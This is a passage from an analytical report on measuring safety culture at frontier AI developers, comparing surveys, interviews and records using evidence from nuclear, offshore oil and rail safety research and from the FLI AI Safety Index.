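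An assessor who studied 60 teams at company X would find excellent agreement but have no way of noticing an influence that makes X's staff as a whole answer favorably. Such an influence affects all 60 teams, so it can't produce differences between them. Studying more teams from X would make the estimate for X more precise but add no information about company Y.

### Counting the cases

In the invented matrix, survey and interview scores for the same trait correlate 0.51. How precise such a figure would be depends on the number of cases:

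| Cases | 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.51 |
|---|---|
| 5 companies | −0.68 to 0.96 |
| 9 companies | −0.23 to 0.88 |
| 60 teams | 0.29 to 0.68 |

With nine companies, the data would be compatible with anything from no agreement to nearly perfect agreement. It would take about 16 companies just to rule out zero agreement, and there may not be that many frontier developers. This uncertainty matters even if the nine are all the frontier developers in the world and there is no sampling error, because an assessor wants to know whether the methods would agree again next year or for a tenth company. Nine pairs of noisy scores are little help with that.

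The interval for 60 teams treats them as independent. If they come from five companies, subtracting each company's average leaves the interval almost unchanged.

Sixty teams are enough to show that the survey and interviews agree to some extent, but discriminant validity depends on differences between correlations, which are harder to estimate. The correlation of 0.51 is 0.22 higher than the 0.29 between the survey score for raising concerns and the interview score for learning. With 60 teams, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.47, so even this comparison is inconclusive. The interval would exclude zero with about 75 teams, but the corresponding comparison between survey and records, 0.30 against 0.12, would need nearly 180. Averaging several comparisons, as Marsh and colleagues do, would reduce these numbers somewhat.

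### What is feasible with few cases

Pooling teams from several companies would provide more cases, but the companies would have to use the same survey and keep comparable logs. If one company logs every passing worry and another logs only formal complaints, the share answered on time measures different things at each. Marsh and colleagues checked that their questions worked the same way in all four countries before pooling them, and an assessor should do the same for companies. Finding enough people would also be hard. At the FAA survey's response rate, a group needed about 43 members for a reliable average, so 200 groups would require about 8,600 people.

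Another option is Bayesian estimation, in which the assessor states in advance which values of the correlation are plausible (the prior) and then combines this with the data. The table below shows two assessors who both observe a correlation of 0.51. One expected moderate agreement because of experience in other fields, and the other expected none.

| Prior estimate and 95% range | After 9 companies | After 60 teams |
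|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (−0.08 to 0.61) | 0.34 (0.01 to 0.61) | 0.45 (0.26 to 0.61) |
| 0 (−0.37 to 0.37) | 0.11 (−0.24 to 0.43) | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.54) |

After nine companies, about four-fifths of the weight in each estimate still comes from the prior. The first assessor could report that the methods agree, with an interval that excludes zero, even though the companies contributed very little to that conclusion. Assessors therefore have to publish the prior, preferably alongside the result from a more skeptical one. Priors can also rule out impossible values such as negative variances, which makes the general model easier to fit. But they can't settle a choice like the one between the two sets of values for the invented matrix, because the data favor neither set and the answer would only reflect the prior.

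The remaining option is to publish the raw matrix with its reliabilities, the number of cases and a confidence interval for each correlation. At least half of the studies that Schmitt and Stults reviewed reported the matrix and discussed it using Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Schmitt and Stults preferred factor models, but they found that different analyses disagree mainly when the evidence is mixed. Two teams that applied the same technique to one of Campbell and Fiske's own matrices, the ratings of trainee clinical psychologists, disagreed about whether it contained four or five distinct traits.

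For a first study of AI developers, the raw matrix seems the best choice. Other researchers could fit their own models to it, or combine it with later matrices until there are enough teams. For comparing companies, even a matrix would look more precise than nine cases allow, so the assessor should publish the nine rows of scores instead.

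## Have surveys, interviews and conduct agreed in other hazardous industries?

Nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have longer records than AI developers, so researchers there have had more chance to compare what staff say with what happens, and they have found some agreement, but not much. Morrow, Koves and Barnes found in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014) that survey scores across US nuclear plants correlate at roughly 0.3 with records of how well the plants run. Surveys of single organizations have sometimes looked reassuring just before an accident, or have looked less reassuring once interviewers asked the same staff for details.

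### Surveys taken before an accident

In 2004, gas blew out of a well on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform whose staff had answered a safety culture survey the year before. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared the survey results with two investigations of the blowout and concluded that the survey could not have predicted the investigators' findings. *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes this relationship as inverse, meaning that the survey results were favorable where the investigators found weaknesses.

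The survey used five-point scales, on which people can agree that their workplace is safe without revealing how they plan a difficult job. Antonsen trusts the investigations more, because they are more thorough and because an organization badly wants to know why an accident happened. But investigators know the outcome, which affects what they look for. World Oil (2008), a trade magazine, blames the loss of control on a culture of optimizing business performance, but credits the recovery to the crew's imagination. About 35 people stayed on the platform after helicopters took the others away, and they broke several safety regulations to restore power and pump drilling mud into the well. An investigator who counted broken rules would rate this crew lower than one who asked how well people respond to danger. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), on Norwegian petroleum regulation,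 warns that investigators who blame "poor culture" may stop looking for other causes too early.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues tested whether a more detailed survey would do better. In September 2013, they gave the staff of a Dutch helicopter squadron 28 sets of five workplace descriptions and asked them to pick the closest match in each set. The descriptions ranged from an immature safety culture to a mature one and were listed in random order. Of the squadron's 76 pilots and crew members, 31 replied. The next month, one of the squadron's helicopters hit a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing.

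Survey respondents had described an open squadron, and half of them treated sharing their mistakes as standard procedure. But just before the accident, the copilot noticed the light post and didn't mention it because it seemed far enough away. The pilot in command also noticed it and chose a path without consulting the crew. The researchers conclude that the survey inversely predicted the accident, because traits that looked mature in the survey were among the accident's causes.

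That conclusion is too strong. A few minutes in one helicopter are little evidence about a squadron of 76, and the researchers themselves assigned each of the investigators' findings to a level of maturity. For example, they put the crew's distraction by bystanders and a flapping tent at the lowest level, though such things can distract anyone. The survey also contained a warning, because the most common answer about what follows a safety report, at 39%, was the description that begins "Nothing changes". The investigators noted that a helicopter had hit a container in a similar accident three years earlier.

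Staff on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, gave a much clearer warning before an explosion killed 11 workers there on April 20, 2010. Two inspectors from Lloyd's Register visited the rig from March 12 to 16 on behalf of its owner, Transocean, and held focus groups and one-on-one interviews with at least 40 workers, according to the law firm Parker Waichman, which cites The New York Times. Many workers feared reprisals if they reported mistakes, and they "often saw unsafe behaviors on the rig", according to the newspaper's *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010). Some also blamed unreliable equipment on a habit of putting drilling before planned maintenance, in a passage that Harper's quotes in *Spotty Record on Oil Rig Safety* (2010).

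Much of what the press called a survey here was conversation, which may be why it picked up a distinction that a single rating would have missed. Almost everyone felt able to raise concerns that people on the rig could fix, according to a passage from the inspectors' report in Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010). ForConstructionPros' *Lesson from the Gulf* (2010) reports that workers were comfortable telling their immediate supervisors about concerns as long as divisional management didn't find out. A survey item like "I can raise safety concerns with my supervisor" would probably have scored well.

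According to Aubrey Daniels International's *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety* (2010), a Transocean spokesperson said the rig had gone seven years without a lost-time incident or major environmental event. But another report for Transocean found that nobody had fully inspected many key components in nearly a decade, which fits what the workers said about maintenance. A lost-time count measures injuries in daily work, so it can stay low while the equipment that controls the well deteriorates.

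Official investigators later addressed safety culture too. According to Morrow and colleagues, the US Coast Guard's 2011 report identified it as a contributing cause, and OHS Insider's *CSB's Report on Deepwater Horizon Incident Addresses Safety Culture Issues* describes a 2016 US Chemical Safety Board report. Both reports came out after newspapers had published the workers' fears, so they may not independently confirm the survey.

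All these comparisons exist because something went wrong. If crews on dozens of other rigs had the same fears and nothing exploded, the Deepwater Horizon survey would be much weaker evidence that surveys can predict accidents. To find out how often surveys and conduct agree, researchers need to compare them at many sites, including those that had no accident.

### Sixty-three nuclear sites

In the summer of 2010, about 100 randomly chosen people at each US nuclear site received a survey, and 48% responded. Morrow and colleagues got usable answers from 2,876 people at 63 of the country's 65 sites. They kept 60 questions on nine topics and correlated each site's average scores with 11 records held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission or the industry's own institute, for both 2010 and 2011. The table shows the correlations for the overall survey score. A negative correlation means that sites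 with better scores had fewer problems.

| Record | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Allegations that staff made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that inspectors linked to a wider weakness | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Of these, findings about human performance | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Of these, findings about identifying and resolving problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
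| Recurring weaknesses that still concerned the regulator | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Rate of events due to human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Rate of staff injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. But the correlations are small, and with 63 sites, a typical value of −0.26 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to −0.01.

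A common source could explain some of this agreement, since staff who had just been through an emergency shutdown might have rated their plant worse that summer. But the survey came before the events of 2011, and the overall score's correlations average −0.27 for that year, against −0.26 for 2010, the survey year. (Morrow and colleagues say agreement tended to be stronger in the survey year, but this isn't true of the overall score's average.) To explain the 2011 correlations, a common source would have to be a problem that lasted into that year, which is close to what the survey is supposed to detect.

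The five records that depend on inspectors' judgment correlate −0.27 with the survey on average, and the three that come most directly from the plant's operation (shutdowns, impurities and lost production) correlate −0.30. This counts against another possible explanation, that inspectors heard staff complain and then went looking for faults, because the survey should then agree best with the records that depend on their judgment.

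So there is convergent evidence that the survey measures something real about how plants run, but the discriminant evidence is weaker. Eight of the nine survey topics correlate between 0.64 and 0.93 with one another across sites, averaging 0.79. The exception is personal responsibility, with items such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Nearly everyone agreed strongly with these items, and the scores had little relation to anything else.

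The study comes close to a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but its records weren't designed to match its survey topics. Two survey topics are similar enough to a type of record to compare. Willingness to raise concerns should correlate with fewer allegations, since staff who trust their managers have less reason to go to the regulator. A questioning attitude, which the survey measured partly by asking whether people promptly identify and report hazardous conditions, should correlate with fewer findings about identifying and resolving problems. Same-trait pairs are in bold, with 2010 first and 2011 second.

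| Survey score | Allegations | Findings about problems |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to raise concerns | **−0.16, −0.38** | −0.24, −0.18 |
| Questioning attitude | −0.41, −0.48 | **−0.37, −0.19** |

The bold values average −0.28 and the others −0.33. By Campbell and Fiske's criterion, the bold values should be clearly larger in size, but they are slightly smaller. Noise in the survey is not the main reason. The differences between sites imply that site averages have a reliability of about 0.51 for willingness to raise concerns and 0.62 for questioning attitude. Correcting for this changes their 2010 correlations with allegations from −0.16 and −0.41 to −0.22 and −0.52, which are no closer together. One unusual site may have strongly influenced the 2010 results, when the highest number of allegations was 66 and the average was six, but the correlations were in the same order in 2011, when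 the highest number was 16.

The survey therefore seems to distinguish better-run plants from worse-run ones, but not to show what a plant is good or bad at. The traits may in fact go together, so that plants where people speak up also find and fix their problems. The correlations among the records would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report them.

The regulator also has a category for weaknesses in a site's "safety conscious work environment", which is a more direct record of freedom to raise concerns. No site had an outstanding issue of this kind at the end of either year, so there was nothing to correlate.

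Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell, in *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture*, propose abandoning the concept of safety culture and studying its components separately, because nobody has agreed on what the whole includes. This would be hard with surveys alone, because the answers in the nuclear results barely distinguish one component from another.

### Self-reported behavior and recorded injuries

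Morrow and colleagues also summarize three meta-analyses, published between 2006 and 2010, of surveys like theirs. Survey scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with employees' own reports of safe behavior, such as following procedures, and between −0.22 and −0.39 with accidents and injuries. Ignoring sign, the midpoints of these ranges are 0.52 and 0.31, so the correlation is about 0.2 stronger when the same people supply both measures.

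That 0.2 is a rough estimate of what a common source can add, and it is probably too high. Behavior is more closely tied to culture than injuries are, because a careless act usually hurts nobody. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which safe behavior predicted the next year's accidents but safety climate did not. Accidents are also rare, so they are a noisy measure.

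Under-reporting widens the gap. Suppose one factory has 20 injuries a year but its frightened staff report only half, while another has 10 and reports them all. Both records show 10 injuries, so the survey would seem to have found a difference that doesn't exist.

People might also rate safety lower because they remember a recent accident, which would inflate the correlation with injuries. One of the meta-analyses, by Clarke, provides some evidence against this. The average correlation was 0.22 in size across 25 studies of accidents before the survey, and 0.35 across six studies of accidents after it. If memories of accidents were producing the agreement, the first figure should have been higher.

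Direct observation avoids both self-reports and under-reporting. The National Academies cite a study by Sexton and Klinect in which pilots who thought their airline was truly committed to safety made fewer errors during audits of their flights. Observed errors are better evidence than pilots' own counts on a questionnaire, though pilots may fly more carefully when watched.

### What interviews revealed

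Between 2010 and 2011, consultants from the risk management company DNV assessed the Norwegian National Rail Administration twice, using questionnaires and more than 200 interviews. The interviews covered the same topics as the questionnaires, lasted about 70 minutes each, and included people from every level of the organization. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, reports that the results of the two methods differed, sometimes greatly.

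Surveys and interviews disagreed most clearly about incident reporting. Staff rated it highly in both years, with response rates of 74% and nearly 80%, so low participation doesn't explain the disagreement. In interviews, they said they reported technical faults and incidents involving other organizations, but not their own mistakes or those of colleagues. They feared punishment and thought it disloyal to report a colleague. Both sets of answers may have been honest, since someone who reports every broken signal can sincerely agree that people report incidents.

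Wording was also a source of method variance. Managers gave noticeably higher ratings on questions that contained the word "safety". When the consultants asked why, a typical answer was that the word triggered "organisational reflexes". The sample survey items for AI developers earlier in this text would have the same problem, since all three contain "safety" or "safer".

Rolfsen concludes that nobody should assess safety culture with questionnaires alone. He doesn't score the interviews, so there is no correlation to report, and the consultants had no separate count of unreported mistakes. But the interviewees' admissions reflected badly on themselves and their colleagues, which makes them more believable than praise. As the first round of interviews was ending, freight cars rolled out of a yard in Oslo and killed three people. Rolfsen sees the accident as an example of what happens when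 an organization stops worrying about what could go wrong, although one accident can't show which method was right.

Bach, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *When Technology Isn't Enough*, describe a later pilot assessment of cybersecurity culture among DNV's own staff in two countries. They chose the countries using a behavioral indicator, how employees responded to fake scam emails sent by the company (simulated phishing). Staff in one country had generally done better than those elsewhere, and staff in the other had done worse.

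| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| People invited to the survey | 258 | 113 |
| Survey respondents | 174 (67%) | 34 (30%) |
| Interviewees | 20 | 10 |

The survey and the interviews didn't cover the same kinds of people. External workers made up 56% of the survey respondents in the first country, but none of them agreed to an interview. The researchers ran the survey first and used the interviews partly to understand its results. They don't describe basing the interview questions on those results. In the second country they could hardly have used the final figures, because the interview period began four days before the survey closed. However, the people who coded the interviews noted where the answers matched or contradicted the survey, so they were not blind to its results.

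The two methods agreed that staff saw cybersecurity as a priority. They also seemed to agree on incident reporting. It had one of the three highest survey scores in both countries, and interviewees generally said they would feel comfortable reporting an incident. But most interviewees in the first country, and all in the second, had only reported phishing. They were unsure how to report anything else, or what was worth reporting. As at the railway, a high score for reporting did not show which incidents people actually reported, though here uncertainty rather than fear limited what they reported.

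The survey didn't reproduce the difference in phishing results. Eight of its nine scores, including the one for careful use of email, showed no significant difference between the countries. The ninth, integrity, was higher in the country with the worse phishing results. This is weak evidence against the survey, because with 34 respondents in one country it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The phishing results also described whole countries, while the survey covered one business area in the first country and several units in the second.

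The response rate was low partly because some employees reported the survey invitation as phishing. The invitation contained a link, and the second country had a policy against links in emails. The survey may therefore have missed some of the most careful employees.

### What carries over to AI developers

In the invented matrix for AI developers, the correlation between a survey score and a record of the same trait is 0.30, close to the nuclear study's result. But the correlation is only 0.12 when the traits differ, compared with an average of 0.33 in the nuclear study, and 0.50 between two survey scores, compared with an average of 0.79 for most of the nuclear topics. The nuclear figures describe whole sites, and teams might differ in more specific ways. Still, an assessor should expect the methods to agree on which teams are better overall before expecting them to agree on the specific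 traits that make those teams better.

If surveys and records agreed as well at AI developers as they do at nuclear plants, their correlation would be 0.26. A correlation of that size reaches statistical significance with 57 teams, but an assessor would need about 114 teams for a four in five chance of detecting it. Morrow and colleagues mention an earlier study by Mearns and others of 13 offshore installations, which is more than the number of frontier AI developers. Its correlations ran in the expected direction, but none was significant.

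Researchers could instead follow one company over time, but this needs many measurements. EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, describes a comparison of one contractor's 2017 and 2020 surveys with its performance indicators. Two surveys give only one change to compare, so any indicator that improved over the same three years will appear to agree.

AI developers' records are likely to be worse at first than those of nuclear plants, which report the same figures to the same bodies every year. When a developer starts logging safety concerns, the count may rise just because people learn that the log exists. Records that don't depend on people's willingness to report would be better, but AI developers have no equivalent of a reactor shutdown or a chemical impurity. Injury rates, the standard outcome in much of the older research, were misleading even on an oil rig.

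Simulated phishing is a more promising model, because it tests office workers on a hazard they can't see and produces frequent results without a real attack. A developer could similarly plant a harmless error in the results of a safety test and record whether the team reports it. If the survey and interviews ask whether people report exactly that kind of problem, all three methods would at least be measuring the same thing.

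## What do surveys, interviews and public records show about AI developers today?

Researchers could compare US nuclear plants because 63 sites had answered the same survey and reported the same figures to the same bodies. No comparable data appear to exist for AI developers. The public evidence on their safety culture consists of a staff survey without published results, a headline figure from a commercial agency, conversations with journalists, some striking acts by employees, and an index whose grades are based mostly on documents.

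### Surveys of staff

AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders who want to report risks, has set up an anonymous survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. A five-minute core survey and an optional ten-minute extension cover barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them. AIWI promises a report, but no results appear to be out yet.

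The survey protects respondents by letting them skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI also says it won't compare or rank companies, so respondents have no reason to make their own employer look better or worse. This should make their answers more honest. But the matrix compares companies or teams, so answers that don't name an employer can't be used in it.

Anonymity also makes it hard to know who is answering. AIWI plans to rely on its recruitment methods, on trivial questions that only insiders could answer, and on checking for contradictory responses. It also monitors metadata on how people move through the survey, although the same page promises "no metadata collection", and nervous respondents might notice the contradiction. Because respondents volunteer and may not name their employer, nobody will be able to calculate a response rate for each company and compare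 it with the 70% that the IAEA's specialists recommend.

The survey page also invites people to book an interview, so both measures could draw on the same volunteers. In interviews, those volunteers could still explain their answers more fully than a fixed set of options allows.

In a survey published by Movchan Agency, a commercial agency, on its own blog, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. That figure has already made headlines. According to Mousicos, 54% of respondents said this had happened more than once. As reasons, 42% named fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% named fear of losing equity.

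The 82% figure is weaker evidence about safety than the headlines suggest. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so an engineer who once said nothing about an exaggerated product demo counts the same as one who said nothing about a dangerous test result. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of frontier developers. Applying the figure to those developers would require knowing how many people the agency asked and where they worked.

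### Interviews with insiders

Journalists have done much of the published interviewing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

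The fears about executives bear on one of the three traits in the matrix, the priority of safety over schedule. The sources may well be right, and they know things that no outsider could learn from documents. But the reporter's two dozen conversations were not structured interviews, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones do. The conversations therefore can't show how common these fears are among a company's employees.

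The article also combines sources from Anthropic and OpenAI with some from elsewhere, so a reader can't tell which company's employees have less confidence in their executives. An assessor would want that comparison.

Fear of a model is also different from a poor safety culture. Rolfsen thought the Norwegian railway was in danger because it had stopped worrying about what could go wrong. By that standard, it is a good sign when engineers argue about whether a model is safe to release. Only their belief that executives won't listen is a bad sign, so a coding scheme would score that belief separately from the arguments.

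In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson mentioned delays to the pretraining of a recent model. An assessor could check both claims against the companies' records. But each company picked its own example to answer its critics, so the assessor would also need to know how often the companies put their schedules ahead of safety work.

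AIWI and Blueprint for Free Speech have published summaries of 16 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026 about safety risks and leadership at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Such cases can show how a company handles a complaint, but not how often it handles one badly, because people whose managers fixed the problem have little reason to contact a whistleblower organization.

Interviews of this kind also cannot show whether things are getting worse. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, described a government-commissioned report in which workers at leading AI companies expressed significant concerns about the safety of their work. Mills's article appeared more than two and a half years later. The worries in it sound more serious, but nobody asked the same people or the same questions both times.

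### Letters, resignations and dismissals

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports both the letter and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic.

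Signing a letter is a behavior, but a high number of signatures is hard to interpret. If a large share of a company's staff signs, they may be alarmed by how the company behaves, which would lower its score, or they may feel safe enough to say in public what employees elsewhere only think, which would raise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an earlier letter, from June 2024, in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public. The hundredfold increase in signatures since then could reflect greater alarm, less fear or a larger workforce. The two letters also asked for different things, and a demand for a slower pace may be easier to sign than a complaint about one's own employer.

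The resignation is just as hard to score. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were caught in a race to build superintelligence first. His comparison is valuable because few people have worked at both companies, but it is one person's judgment, and he knew OpenAI at an earlier time than he knew Anthropic.

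Nolan reports that two current Anthropic employees then publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. Their posts count against the company on the priority of safety over schedule but in its favor on freedom to raise concerns, because two team leaders felt able to criticize their employer under their own names. An assessor who recorded only that "Anthropic staff criticized the company" would have to give that fact a single score and would miss one of these two findings.

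Dismissals are difficult to interpret as evidence about freedom to raise concerns because their motives are usually disputed. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation, and think this alone sends a message to the remaining staff. In October, three more dismissed researchers warned that their firings could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026).

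An assessor who counts every dismissal that follows a complaint will sometimes blame a company for firing someone who deserved it. Counting only proven retaliation would give nearly every company a count of zero, so it would be better to publish both.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's index is closer to a usable dataset because it grades nine companies on the same scale. The Summer 2026 edition covers 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and seven AI researchers and governance experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best.

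The evidence includes a questionnaire that the institute sent to the companies rather than to their staff. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. Almost half of its 34 questions concern whistleblowing, but Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped that part by replying that nothing had changed since the year before. The answers are official company statements. For example, OpenAI said that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures but leave staff free to go to regulators. Finding out whether its engineers know this, and would trust it, would require asking them.

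Safety culture appears most directly in the indicator on reporting culture, which combines six kinds of evidence:

- documented whistleblowing cases
- the use of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements
- signals from leaders that encourage or discourage dissent
- outside evidence on whether staff feel safe to speak
- leaks of safety information
- departures linked to how the company governs safety

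A matrix would keep these indicators separate, because some are conduct, some are statements and one would normally come from a survey. Combining them hides any disagreement between them. Some are also ambiguous. For example, the Future of Life Institute treats few leaks as good practice because it takes them as a sign that the company is dealing with problems internally, but employees who are afraid of being caught will also leak very little.

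The institute sets a benchmark for the survey part, that at least 70% of staff should agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", but its entries for the nine companies include no such result. This is the most conspicuous gap in the public evidence, because the benchmark is close to the survey item that a matrix would need and any developer could ask the question within a week. A company could meet the benchmark even if most of its staff had at some point kept quiet in a meeting, since the benchmark covers how people feel now and Movchan Agency asked whether they had ever stayed silent.

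### A policy and a gag order

The Future of Life Institute also rates each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Anthropic scores 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while no other company scores above 1.0.

The reviewers thought Meta's attempts to suppress dissent undermined a reasonable policy. In one case, Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach of the agreement she signed when she left.

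The policy rating did contain a warning in one of its 29 items, which covers whether the company explicitly says that non-disparagement agreements can't be used to prevent whistleblowing about safety. Anthropic and Google score 9 on it, OpenAI scores 7 and Meta scores 0. The overall score averages five groups of items, so Meta's zero hardly affects it. Full marks on this item would have raised Meta's overall score only from 4.7 to 5.0. Much of the apparent conflict between policy and conduct therefore comes from the averaging, since the enforcement of such agreements is consistent with the rating on this item alone.

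The case is also an imperfect measure of how Meta would treat an engineer who reports a dangerous model, because it concerns a memoir by a former policy executive and Meta told the institute that it is developing new channels for reporting catastrophic risks. But an engineer deciding whether to speak up may pay more attention to the arbitration than to channels that are still being developed.

Publishing a policy is also a form of conduct, and companies have made some progress on it. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal by AIWI, found that five of the six companies it examined didn't publish their whistleblowing policies. By the summer of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs. AIWI states that the appeal judges only transparency, not the quality of the protections, the culture or any history of retaliation.

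### Why a blank record is not a good record

The institute describes reporting culture at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral with the same sentence, stating that there is no public or media record of whistleblowers, retaliation, disputes over non-disclosure agreements or leaks. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat this, with some finding too little to evaluate and others noting that there had also been no reported incidents.

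An assessor can infer almost nothing from the blanks, because employees who were afraid to complain would leave the same blank as employees who were content. A case enters the public record only if an employee complains, the complaint gets outside the company, and a journalist or a court takes it up. None of the three companies has a public whistleblowing policy, and according to the Future of Life Institute, China, where DeepSeek and Z.ai are based, has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers.

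The entry for Google DeepMind has the opposite problem, because it includes two cases that have nothing to do with AI safety. In one, a Google saleswoman reported a manager's misconduct, and a judge later dismissed her claims of retaliation. In the other, a former Google Cloud director says he suffered for reporting a supervisor's drinking. Google is a very large employer that reporters watch closely, so it will accumulate such cases however well it treats its AI researchers.

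The list is incomplete even for well-covered companies. In February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers had left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings about risk. Safety-related departures are one of the six kinds of evidence, and these happened months before the institute's June cutoff, but they don't appear in its entries on reporting culture.

The safest treatment is to leave the score missing, as an interview coder would if nobody had a relevant event to describe. If an assessor instead gave blank records full marks, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral would have some of the best conduct scores and some of the worst policy scores (0.0, 0.0 and 0.5), and good policies would seem to go with bad conduct. Giving blank records the lowest mark would make policies and conduct seem to agree. Either correlation would come from the assessor's rule for blank records, not from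 the companies' behavior.

### Do six grades measure six things?

The institute's panel grades each company in six domains. If the Governance and Accountability grade, which includes reporting culture, measures something distinct, it shouldn't closely match the other five. The institute doesn't report correlations between the domains, so those in the table below were calculated for this report by converting the letter grades to points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and correlating the domains across the nine companies.

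| | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Frameworks | 0.95 | | | | |
| Existential Safety | 0.91 | 0.85 | | | |
| Governance | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.89 | | |
| Information Sharing | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 | |
| Current Harms | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The 15 correlations between the six domains average 0.85. Current Harms, the domain that relies most on benchmarks run by outsiders, has an average correlation of 0.72 with the other five. Those five have an average correlation of 0.92 with one another, higher than the 0.79 among most of the survey topics in the nuclear study.

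The table is what Campbell and Fiske call a monomethod triangle. It covers six traits but uses only one method, a panel that reads evidence and assigns grades. Without a second method there is no validity diagonal, so the table can't show whether any of the grades is right. The high correlations could have several causes.

One explanation is that the companies really differ in general quality. A developer with a large safety staff can run more tests, write a more detailed framework and publish more research, so it would deserve good grades in several domains.

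The same facts also count more than once. Z.ai and Mistral have no published safety framework. This lowers their grade for Safety Frameworks and appears again in the evidence sheet for Information Sharing, because both had pledged to publish one. Answering the institute's questionnaire is an indicator in Information Sharing, and the answers also provide evidence for other domains. The five companies that answered have the five highest overall scores. xAI answered for the previous edition but not this one, and fell from fourth place to seventh, although the reviewers also had other reasons for marking it down.

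A halo effect is also possible, like the one Thorndike suspected in ratings of teachers. The institute limits this by assigning reviewers only to their domains of expertise. But it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how many domains each person graded or how closely the reviewers agreed.

Finally, the grades may partly measure disclosure. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. In most of the domains, a company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing would look much like one that doesn't test them at all.

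Current Harms may correlate less with the other domains because outsiders can run benchmarks on a model regardless of what its developer publishes, so a secretive company can still do well. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which disclose little about how they work, both received a C− for Current Harms and nothing above a D in any other domain. The reviewers specifically credited Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results. These two companies account for almost all of the difference in correlations. Without them, Current Harms correlates 0.91 on average with the other five domains, and those five still correlate 0.92 on average with one another.

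One would expect this if disclosure drives the other five grades, but also if the two companies had trained their models to refuse harmful requests and neglected everything else. The outside benchmarks are only four of the nine indicators in Current Harms. The others include safety incidents and military use, and the same panel assigns the grade, so the domain is at best a partly separate method of measurement.

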